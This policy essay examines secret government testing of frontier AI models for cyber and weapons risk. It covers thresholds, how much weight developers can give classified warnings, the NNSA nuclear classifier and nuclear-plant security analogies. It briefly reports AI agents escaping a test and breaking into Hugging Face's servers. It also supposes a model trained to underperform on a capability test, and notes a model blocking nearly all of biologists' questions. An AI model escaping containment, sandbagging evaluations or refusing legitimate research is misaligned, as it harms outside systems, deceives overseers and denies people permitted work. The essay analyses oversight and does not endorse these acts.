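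Protect Democracy argues that secrecy removes the usual checks, because courts cannot identify the decisions they would review and Congress has not seen the terms of the programme it would oversee. Outsiders can dispute a result when the threshold is public. Anthropic published the threshold and margin of error for its planning trial, so anyone could see that Claude Opus 4 might have reached the threshold. If the NSA had a borderline result, only the people it chose to tell would know.

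Secrecy may also cause outside safety researchers to duplicate the government's work or miss its gaps. Protect Democracy cites a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. People trying to prevent a repeat could read both documents but could not find out whether the government's framework tests for this kind of escape.

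The government could reply that secret programmes can have secret oversight. Judges can inspect withheld records in private, and congressional committees can hold closed hearings. Other proposals would bring in outside assessors with security clearances. These checks would work even if the threshold stayed secret, but they require the government to show someone the documents. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

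### Predicting the result

The order lets developers deal with uncertainty by asking about a model while they are still building it. Axios reported that companies wanted answers early. A prompt yes-or-no answer would let a company plan the release of that model, but not necessarily the next one.

Suppose a developer scores its models out of 100 on its own hacking test, and the NSA has told it that models scoring 40 and 55 were not covered but one scoring 70 was. If the NSA's tests rank models in the same order as the developer's, the threshold falls between 55 and 70 on the developer's test. A new model that scores 50 is probably not covered, but the developer can't predict whether one that scores 62 is. If the NSA has changed its tests since its last answer, even the prediction for the model scoring 50 is unreliable.

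A company that releases a model every few weeks could quickly work out roughly where the threshold is from its past results, while a newcomer with its first strong model would have none to learn from. The secrecy would therefore burden new developers most, and it would do little to hide the threshold from the largest companies.

### The case for a secret test

The White House has not published a full argument for keeping the benchmarking process secret, but there are good reasons to hide at least the questions.

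A developer could train a model for a public test. Suppose the test has 100 hacking problems and a model is covered if it solves 60. A dishonest developer whose model can solve 80 could train it to fail 25 of them, so that it scores 55 and avoids coverage with its ability to attack real networks almost intact. An honest developer could also distort the result by accident. If the answers were online, a weak model might learn them during training, score 75 and be covered even though it is harmless.

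Publishing the test could also help attackers. Its problems would show which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and some might rely on unpatched flaws in real software, which attackers could then exploit.

These reasons are much weaker for the threshold than for the questions. Knowing that the pass mark is 60 doesn't teach an attacker how to break into a network. A developer that knew the mark could aim for 59, but if officials have set the threshold correctly, a model that really performs at that level is acceptable. The main danger is measurement error, because some models that score 59 would score higher if tested again. Officials could allow for this by setting the threshold a little lower.

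A pass mark would mean little to a developer that couldn't see the test, but officials could express it by comparison with a known model. CAISI made a similar comparison when it reported that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a result readers can understand without seeing the test questions. If the NSA named a released model as its reference, attackers would learn roughly how capable a model can be without extra scrutiny, but they can already estimate which models hack best from published results, including AISI's. The NSA would also have to name a new reference model whenever it moved the threshold, which would alert developers to the change.

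## Whether a developer can rely on a finding it cannot inspect

A developer that receives an official verdict without the evidence still has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose an official tells a company that its new model could help terrorists make a weapon, and that the reasons are secret. A sceptic would say that the company cannot build a risk assessment on this warning:

1. A developer's risk assessment is justified only if the developer can justify its scenario, its test and its threshold.
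2. A bare official conclusion justifies none of these.
3. So an assessment that rests on a bare official conclusion is unjustified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the company can rely on the warning only if at least one premise is false.

### What it takes to justify an assessment

Amazon tries to justify all three parts in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which describes a study in which 527 people planned imaginary attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model, some had only a search engine, and some started with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day.

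For most of the scenarios, the researchers chose people with a little scientific training, reasoning that complete beginners could not act on a model's advice and experts would not need it. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted an improvement as real uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale.

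For one of their thresholds, the researchers compared the specialists' estimates for plans made with the model against the rate at which past plotters had managed to use a weapon. Where the technical and operational specialists differed, the researchers used the lower of the two groups' averages.

| Weapon | Historical record | Threshold | Estimate for plans made with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
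| Chemical | Attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 plots | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | Attackers used an agent in 23 of 89 plots | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | Attackers used an agent in 3 of 42 plots | 7% | 23% |
| Nuclear | In 4 of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers, nobody recovered the material | 17% | 8% |

Only the radiological plans exceeded this threshold. They also showed material uplift, so Amazon added safeguards and retested the model, which then stayed within the limits.

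Outsiders can dispute the figures because they are public. The radiological threshold is low because past radiological plotters nearly always failed, and the chemical threshold is high because chemical plotters often succeeded. On this measure, a 23% chance of success would therefore count as acceptable for a chemical plan but not for a radiological one. A critic might reasonably want the same limit for both.

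Outsiders cannot examine the nuclear threshold in the same way, because it comes from a non-public database at the University of Maryland. Gupta and colleagues give the totals, but readers have to trust that the researchers counted the cases correctly. If the sceptic's standard rules out all such trust, it also rules out part of this assessment and a great deal of ordinary science.

### Taking an expert's word

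The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, who divided the work because no one person had the time or knowledge to do all of it. Each relied on results that he or she could not personally justify.

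If he is right, the sceptic's first premise is false. A developer could let a competent agency choose the scenario, run the test and set the threshold, and reasonably accept the result. But if the developer wants to do its own testing, an official's word that a model is dangerous doesn't give it enough information to write a test question, even if it is reasonable to believe the official.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that an expert must be honest, competent and careful, and must know the limits of their own knowledge. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise such as qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records.

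Someone choosing a surgeon can usually get several of these. Hospitals keep records of how operations turn out, a second surgeon can look at the same scan, and a regulator can stop a bad doctor from practising.

A company that receives a secret warning has much less information for judging it. The company can check qualifications to some extent, since the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) clearly employs people who understand nuclear weapons. It can also consider whether officials expect more blame for failing to foresee an attack than for blocking medical research with a false alarm, which would lead them to warn too often. But it cannot examine the officials' arguments, and it may not know whether anyone disagreed.

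A public summary that hides disagreement among experts can seriously mislead a developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports ratings from three chemistry experts on how much the model would help someone develop a weapon. On the company's scale of 0 to 4, two experts gave it 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. If a government panel split the same way and published only the average, a developer would read that the model scored 2 and gave moderate help, which none of the experts believed.

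The track record is the hardest thing to replace, because catastrophic attacks are rare. If one agency puts the chance of an attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%, ten years without an attack would have a probability of 90% under the first estimate and 82% under the second. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing from those ten years about which agency to trust.

Agencies also make predictions that developers can check within weeks, such as how well a new model will do on a hacking test. A good record on these would be evidence of an agency's technical skill, but weaker evidence that it can judge what terrorists intend, because that takes different sources and staff.

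The sceptic's second premise is also too strong, because a conclusion from a trustworthy agency can help justify a scenario. If intelligence officials say a certain kind of group is looking for a pathogen, a developer has a reason to study that group, even if it never learns how they know. But the sceptic is right about the test, and right about the threshold except when an agency comments on a particular model. If an agency says a named model is too dangerous to release, the developer at least knows that the agency's limit is no higher than that model's ability.

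### How far a warning should move an estimate

A hypothetical example shows how much the agency's reliability matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that its model gives real uplift to attackers, and an agency then warns that the model is dangerous.

The strength of the warning as evidence is the chance that the agency would issue it if the danger were real, divided by the chance that it would issue it anyway. If the agency warns about 80% of models that give real uplift and 20% of models that do not, the strength is 80/20, or 4. The developer multiplies its odds by this number:

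1/9 × 4 = 4/9.

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. If the developer has decided to restrict the model when the probability reaches 25%, the warning is enough to justify the restriction.

The developer could do this calculation only because the example supplied the agency's rates. A real agency that keeps its past warnings secret gives outsiders no way to work them out. The result changes a good deal with the strength of the warning:

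| Strength of the warning | Probability of real uplift |
|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 53% |

If the finding's strength could be anywhere from 1 to 10, the probability could be anywhere from 10% to 53%, so the developer cannot tell whether its threshold has been crossed.

A statistician might reply that the developer should average over the possibilities. Suppose the agency is one of two kinds. A discerning agency warns about 80% of dangerous models and 8% of harmless ones, and an indiscriminate agency warns about 80% of both. If the developer thinks the two equally likely, it should expect a warning about 80% of dangerous models and 44% of harmless ones. A warning is then about 1.8 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, and it raises the probability of real uplift from 10% to only 17%. If the developer is 80% sure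 that the agency is discerning, the ratio is about 3.6 and the probability rises to 28%.

Averaging produces a single figure, but that figure is below the line in one case and above it in the other, only because the developer started with a different level of trust in the agency. The developer would need to start out about 74% sure that the agency is discerning for the warning to bring the figure to 25%. The natural evidence for that would be the agency's past warnings and their outcomes, which the agency has kept secret.

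### When the warning repeats what the developer knows

Even a warning from an excellent agency adds nothing if it rests entirely on evidence the developer has already counted. Suppose the agency bases its warning only on the published tests the developer used to reach its estimate of 10%. The estimate should stay at 10%, but a developer that treats the warning as new evidence with a strength of 4 will wrongly raise it to 31% and restrict the model.

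Partial overlap is more likely. If half the warning's strength comes from the published tests (a factor of 2) and the rest from an informant (another factor of 2), only the informant's part is new to the developer. The developer should raise its estimate to 18%, which is below its threshold.

Governments ask developers what they think, as DHS did for its 2024 report, so a company that later cites such a report in support of its own view could easily be citing its own input.

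The same problem arises when several governments agree. Suppose an American and a British agency each issue a warning with a strength of 4. If they reached their views separately, the combined strength is 16 and the developer's estimate should rise from 10% to 64%. If both relied on the same informant, the second warning adds nothing and the estimate should rise only to 31%. Goldman made a similar point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Their agreement provides no more evidence than the guru does alone. Allied intelligence services share a lot of material, so a developer should not assume their warnings are independent.

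An agency could deal with much of this, without exposing a source, by telling the developer which of its published results it had used.

### The appeal of secret information

People may also give a warning too much weight simply because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In one, secret information influenced participants' recommendations about foreign political candidates more than public information did. In another, participants rated documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council more highly when the documents were marked secret.

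In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, the researchers described one experiment that used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The government had released both under the Freedom of Information Act, so the researchers could present the same text as secret to some people and as public to others. Any difference in the ratings therefore could not come from a difference in content. They also found that people thought a national security decision was wiser and better reasoned when the information behind it was labeled secret.

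Two later studies are related but don't repeat these experiments. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, which found that statements from unnamed officials can increase support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* uses three survey experiments to study whether Americans approve of their government hiding its part in a foreign conflict, rather than whether they believe secret information.

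Valuing secret information more highly can be sensible. An intercepted message may reveal something that no public source could, and War on the Rocks argues that advisers are more candid in private. But Travers and colleagues found that people mistakenly treat the label as a sign of quality even when the text is the same. They studied foreign policy documents, so their results don't show how far an AI company should discount a warning about its model. Still, a modest error would be enough to change a decision. If the word "classified" led the company to treat a warning with a strength of 2 as if it had a strength of 4, its estimate would unjustifiably rise from 18% to 31% and cross the threshold.

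A company can guard against this by asking its staff to give a warning a numerical rating before they learn whether it is classified. They would see the wording, the type of evidence and the agency's relevant experience, and someone else would withhold the classification label until they had recorded their rating.

### What developers say when they lack the material

Developers run into secret information most often when dealing with nuclear weapons, and they have handled the problem in different ways. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had used no US classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear and radiological tests. It said this "limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process" and that a comprehensive evaluation would need help from the Department of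 Energy. Based on the unclassified information it had, OpenAI believed that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons.

The missing information affects the grading as well as the questions. If a model suggests a solution to a problem in weapon design, an examiner without access to the classified answer may be unable to tell whether the solution would work, and could therefore record a dangerous answer as a mistake.

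The 2024 statement is out of date. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, was the first published under a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers OpenAI tests for. In their comparison of company frameworks, Gupta and colleagues record that OpenAI has downgraded part of the CBRN range.

Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and leaves this testing to the government. The NNSA has evaluated Anthropic's models under a formal partnership since February 2024, but gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information. Anthropic does not publish the results. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* explains that the sensitivity of the subject makes these risks hard for a private firm to evaluate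 alone.

Hardwig's argument can support this kind of reliance. The NNSA has the expertise and examines the model itself, so Anthropic does not have to turn a vague conclusion into a test. But the company still has to trust a result it cannot check, and its readers have to trust both the company and the agency.

Anthropic said in the same card that its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme was less clear than it would have liked. One reason was that "information access restrictions" limited what it knew about attackers.

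The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear or radiological risks. The NNSA may well have tested the models for these, but the card gives no result and doesn't explain why. OpenAI's 2024 statement was more informative because it described the gap.

Amazon has a third approach. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported an outside study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans but was below the risk threshold for nuclear weapons. The study by Gupta and colleagues shows how a company can test for nuclear risk without weapon secrets. Participants in the nuclear part had to plan how to obtain and smuggle material, but did not have to design a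 device.

There is a good case for this choice. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that developers can make significant progress against nuclear misuse without discussing how nuclear devices work. Terrorists might be able to build a crude device from public information, so their main difficulty would be getting the nuclear material. But a state that already has the material faces other difficulties, and a smuggling test cannot show whether a model would help with those.

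Developers also withhold details of their CBRN threat models to prevent misuse, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The paper adds that companies' statements about themselves are less credible than statements from outsiders without a conflict of interest, but that outside assessors often lack the access they need. If a company bases a secret threat model on a secret government finding, the public has to trust both without seeing either, and the company may be the only party that knows how the finding led to the model.

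### Which decisions a summary can support

A public summary can help a developer set priorities. If a credible agency reports that extremists are more interested in one kind of weapon than another, a company with time for only one study can study that kind first. It loses little if the agency is wrong, because it can do the other study later.

A summary can also justify caution, especially when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose restrictions would completely prevent the harm from a dangerous model. The 25% line then makes sense if that harm would be four times as great as the harm from the restrictions. If it would be 100 times as great, the line should be 1%, and a developer whose own estimate is 10% should restrict the model even if the official warning is worthless. In the most serious cases, the developer may therefore not need to know how strong the warning is.

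Caution can also do harm, as biologists found when Anthropic blocked almost all their questions to Fable 5. A developer that restricts a model because of a warning it cannot inspect should decide in advance when to review the restrictions and what test result would lead it to lift them. Otherwise, an agency that warns about everything could keep useful models from researchers indefinitely.

Like the DHS report and the UK paper, most summaries leave the developer to write its own test questions and choose its own threshold. Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.6 shows how a result could depend on that threshold. The company asked experts with doctorates to use the model to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, then counted their critical failures out of a possible 18. It had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts,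 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. The participants averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the result. An average of 3 would have been a warning sign under the old threshold but not under the new one.

A summary is least useful as evidence that a risk is low. Suppose the agency that warns about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones examines a model and raises no concern. The developer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.7%, which is still above a 1% threshold. If the agency never examined the model, the estimate should stay at 10%. A developer that doesn't know whether the agency examined the model therefore cannot treat its silence as reassurance.

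Caveats also matter more when a finding is reassuring. The public version of the US estimate on Iraq left out several caveats, which made a threat look more certain. If a summary of an AI assessment left out the words "for people without scientific training", a finding that a model gives little help would appear to cover trained chemists, even though the assessment had not studied them. Before citing an official reassurance, a developer should at least be able to state which model the agency tested, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what kind of attacker the agency considered.

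## Ways to give developers access without publishing

A government that will not publish a finding can still show it to selected people or give a developer material derived from it. This is hard to organise quickly, as the failed plan to distribute the H5N1 methods shows, but US agencies already use several such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reads the secret findings | What the developer takes away | What it may write down |
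|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for some staff | A few employees | Their advice | The decision, but not the reasons |
| A government test | Officials | A result | Usually only the result, if the agency agrees |
| A safeguard built from secret knowledge | Officials, who give the developer an extract | A working filter | How the filter performs |
| A restricted but unclassified document | Officials; approved readers see the document | A scenario to plan against | A general description; the details stay in restricted files |
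| A cleared outside assessor | The assessor | A second opinion | Whatever the assessor can release |

Power companies, banks and nuclear plants have more experience with these arrangements than AI developers do, and auditors have examined how well some of them worked.

### Clearing some of a company's staff

The most direct method is to give a few employees security clearances and let them read the assessment. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) records that DHS authorised 256 clearances for private-sector partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024, through programmes that share information about cyber threats. The FBI also gives some company staff short-term access after a shorter background check.

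A cleared employee learns more than anyone else at the company but can share very little of it. Suppose she has read the secret assessment of forged rail tickets and knows that her company's new model can open almost enough station gates to reach the government's threshold. At the release meeting she can recommend more safeguards, but she cannot explain why. Her colleagues may trust her because they know her work, but they cannot check whether she has misread the assessment or whether it applies to their model. Readers of the company's risk report have even less reason to trust her judgment, because they have never met her.

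She would also have trouble turning what she read into a test. A test question based on the assessment might have the same classification, and the company could then run it only on an approved secure system. Federal agencies have had a similar problem with cyber threat indicators, which are clues to an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The Commerce and Justice departments told their auditors that agencies could not use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer the indicators to those systems.

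DHS's 2024 proposal to train vetted model evaluators would ease this problem only for material that officials had kept unclassified.

### How useful companies found secret briefings

Companies have often been disappointed by what the government tells them about cyber threats. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 56 industry representatives. Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010) reports that only 27% were getting timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent. Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Tensions Between Public, Private Sector* puts the figure for access to classified or sensitive information at 16%. The survey is small and old, but later reviews found similar problems.

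In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), 13 of 21 federal and outside bodies named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as an obstacle. Transport officials said that only companies with cleared staff could attend some classified briefings. The Transportation Security Administration received classified reports that attackers had targeted transport companies, but the reports masked the companies' names. The agency struggled to get the names revealed, and without them it could not warn the companies.

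In another GAO review, summarised by JD Supra, half of the private-sector respondents said that threat information was out of date by the time DHS shared it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018), companies often considered secret briefings irrelevant, because the attackers who target government agencies may not be the ones who target private firms. Even the Treasury complained that other agencies' information was typically classified, which made it much less useful, and that declassified versions often lacked context.

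Delay would probably matter less for AI threat models than for cyber indicators. A cyber indicator may be useless within days because an attacker can change servers overnight, but a finding about why past plotters failed to make a weapon could stay relevant for years. Missing context would matter just as much as it does for cyber indicators, since a developer needs to know which kind of plotter the finding describes.

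### Government tests that return only a result

An agency can also test a developer's model itself instead of sharing its findings. The NNSA does this for Anthropic. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists had been trying to misuse Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that the pilot programme later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

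The agency can grade the model against classified knowledge, but the developer gets little help in fixing a failure. If the agency reports only that a model gave dangerous answers to 6 of 50 questions, the developer does not know which subjects to restrict, so it may block far too much or miss the problem entirely.

Agencies have a reason to give such brief results, because a developer could learn about the secret questions by changing its model slightly and asking for another test. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, and each additional retest may reveal more about an agency's concerns. The June 2026 executive order leaves agencies similar discretion over their classified cyber tests, requiring them to share assessments only "as appropriate".

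### The nuclear classifier

After about a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA built a safeguard that the company could run itself. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement of the safeguard on 21 August 2025. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, and it separates conversations that may concern the development of nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

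The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs based on its testing. Anthropic says the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let it be shared with the company's team. Anthropic does not name the level, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who built the classifier needed clearances. The NNSA kept other information classified, and Anthropic had to protect the confidentiality of what its users had typed.

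The two organisations therefore tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

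The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones by mistake. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind the test contained. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so if *p* is the harmful share of the test,

*p* × 5.2% = 3.8%,

which makes *p* about 73%. A test of 300 prompts would have had about 220 harmful ones and 80 harmless ones.

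Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations has a 0.98⁸⁰ chance, or about one in five, of making no mistakes on 80 of them. A 2% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in use. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, 10 of them harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones but also flag about 2,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

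The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a percentage of real Claude conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these flags with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together and so has more context. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well on real conversations but doesn't give its false-alarm rate on them.

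It also does not give a detection rate for real traffic, which would require knowing about the harmful conversations the classifier missed. Its main example of a successful detection comes from Anthropic's red team, whose testers did not know the classifier was running. The classifier flagged the deliberately concerning prompts they sent. This is better evidence than the original test because the testers had not written their prompts for the classifier, but they were Anthropic employees rather than attackers trying to hide their purpose.

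The NNSA test has another limitation. The classifier came from the agency's list of warning signs and the test prompts came from its examples, so a high score mainly shows that Anthropic turned the agency's advice into software accurately, but not that the list covers everything people in a real weapons programme would ask. Outsiders cannot see the list, and Anthropic cannot fully check it against findings that remain classified.

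Even so, Anthropic got more from this arrangement than it would have from a result alone. It can run the classifier every day, see which conversations it flags and correct its mistakes without asking the NNSA to review each one.

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum so that they could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A later Anthropic announcement about scientific work with the Energy Department listed the classifier among past projects. Anthropic hoped to expand its arrangements with the department, but described the next stage only as "potential future arrangements". CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing, which is different from supplying a safeguard.

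### An earlier safeguard built on secrets

The US government had already tried using classified information to protect companies that could not see it. Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which began in 2012, DHS gave classified threat indicators to approved security companies, which used them to block suspicious traffic for their customers. The Council on Foreign Relations described the service as a "black box" because customers could not tell what their provider had blocked or why.

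The service grew slowly. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that vetting a provider could take eight months. In March 2014 only two providers were operating, and they served three of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. One provider said that most of the information it received was unclassified and available elsewhere.

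In December 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS then in charge, shut the service down. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, CISA had concluded that the successes of classified indicators didn't justify their technology and staffing costs, and it moved to an unclassified service.

A developer can test whether secret government help improves its filter. It can build one version from public material and another with that help, run both on the same prompts, and count the harmful prompts that only the second version catches.

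### The design basis threat

In a more demanding arrangement, the government describes an attack and requires nuclear power companies to defend their plants against it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial plants, calls this description the "design basis threat". The description specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* distinguishes two versions, one for sabotage and one for the theft of nuclear material.

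NRC's (2007) public regulation gives only a general description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must defend against. The specifics are in separate documents that, according to NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), contain classified information and "safeguards information", which is unclassified but restricted by law. When NRC (2022) revised its guidance on the threat, it withheld the text from the public and made it available to affected plants and to cleared stakeholders who needed it. Plant managers use the details to write a security plan, which they must also keep from the public. They can tell their neighbours that the plant meets the requirement, but not how many attackers it can repel.

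GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains how the NRC chooses the threat that plants must defend against. Its analysts study intelligence from other agencies and recommend which terrorist capabilities to include, and the five commissioners decide. The commissioners include only what they think a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, so the chosen threat is neither a forecast nor the worst attack imaginable. The rules also exempt plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". This exemption dates from 1967, when regulators had in mind a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant.

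The NRC then tests each plant with mock attacks, which it has run since 1991. A plant manager therefore has the scenario, test and threshold that an AI developer usually lacks after reading a public summary. The NRC has taken responsibility for judging whether the intelligence is right, so the plant only has to show that its defences would hold.

A government could do something similar for AI. It could describe a group of misusers by their number, education, budget and persistence, and give the details to developers in a restricted document. A test team could then act as the group and try to get past each model's safeguards. A developer could report publicly that its safeguards had passed, even if only approved readers knew exactly what the group could do.

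#### How industry influenced a secret requirement

The NRC's experience also shows the risks of consulting industry on a draft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its analysts drafted a tougher threat and showed it to the industry. Companies objected that some of the weapons would be too expensive to defend against, or belonged to the kind of enemy the government should handle. The analysts then dropped some weapons from their recommendations. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts did this after further analysis of the intelligence, but GAO thought the process made it look as though they did it because of cost. The commissioners also rejected two weapons that the analysts considered plausible, without explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably face.

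The final version, adopted in April 2003, was still stricter than the one before, with more attackers and a larger vehicle bomb. By the industry's figures, plants had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since the 2001 attacks. But secrecy made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubted the new requirement was strict enough.

The NRC later changed its procedure. According to GAO, the threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before the agency seeks comments from industry, and another branch evaluates the comments first. Agencies that consult AI developers would need the same separation. A company that could comment on a secret threshold before officials had settled it might argue for one that its next model already met, and the public would have no way to notice. In the nuclear case, outsiders learned of the problem because GAO's auditors could read the restricted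 documents, and they put the details in a classified report and published the rest.

#### Who runs the test

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading the mock attacks by 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will then run the exercises while the NRC chooses the target and observes. Inspectors will stop labelling the outcome "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that plant staff know their buildings best and can make the attacks more realistic, and that both sides will learn more if nobody is trying to win.

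The risk is that a plant will be better prepared for a mock attack it has helped to plan. GAO's auditors saw a similar problem when someone failed to keep a scenario secret, and the guards may have performed better because they knew it in advance.

In June 2026 the NRC also proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader performance standards, which it expected to save the industry at least $557 million over 30 years without weakening adequate protection (NRC, 2026). In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman said the aim was to save owners money and objected that plants could replace their armed guards with local police.

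Strict testing by the regulator matters more when the requirement is secret, because outsiders have little else to rely on. If an AI developer tested its own safeguards against a restricted scenario, the public would have to trust both the scenario and the test.

### Cleared outside assessors

A government can also give an outside specialist access to its evidence and ask for a second opinion. In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed this for the classified cyber tests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She is concerned that nobody outside the NSA has the expertise and authority to catch its mistakes.

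Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models. Publishing these criteria would help companies without exposing any test questions.

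The centres have an advantage over commercial testers because their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff, so Liu thinks the added time and expense would be manageable. The time could still be a problem, because a one-week review would use almost a quarter of the government's 30 days with a covered model.

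Independence from the government is harder to secure. The Defense Department sponsors the centres and includes the NSA, so a centre that found fault with the NSA would be criticising part of its own sponsor. The centres' existing relationships with these agencies, which Liu counts as a strength, could also make assessors reluctant to disagree. The assessors would be more convincing if they also reported to Congress, or if another department paid for the reviews.

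A developer would gain most if the assessor published the agency's track record. Suppose the NSA predicts which models will be able to break into a certain kind of network, and later tests show which ones can. The assessor could publish the share of dangerous models that the NSA had flagged and the share of harmless models that it had also flagged. A developer needs both numbers to decide how much a warning should change its estimate of a model's risk, and publishing them need not expose a source or a test question.

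Like the order's tests, the proposal covers only cyber capabilities. A government that wanted a similar check on biological or nuclear findings would need assessors with different expertise.

### Developers left out

All these arrangements are easiest for a large American company. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that foreign ownership counts against a company that wants clearances, and that many chief executives are unwilling to undergo a background check even if they are US citizens. Officials from an industry council told GAO that US companies with operations abroad could not always get restricted but unclassified documents either. An AI company with safety researchers in San Francisco and London might have to keep half the team away from the scenario it was supposed to test, and a foreign developer might get nothing.

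Small companies have fewer people to clear and less money for secure rooms. GAO heard that some infrastructure operators had only 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity staff. Finding out how to apply for a clearance can also be difficult. GAO recommended that the Transportation Security Administration give its staff who deal with surface transport companies consistent advice about clearance applications, and the agency has since done so.

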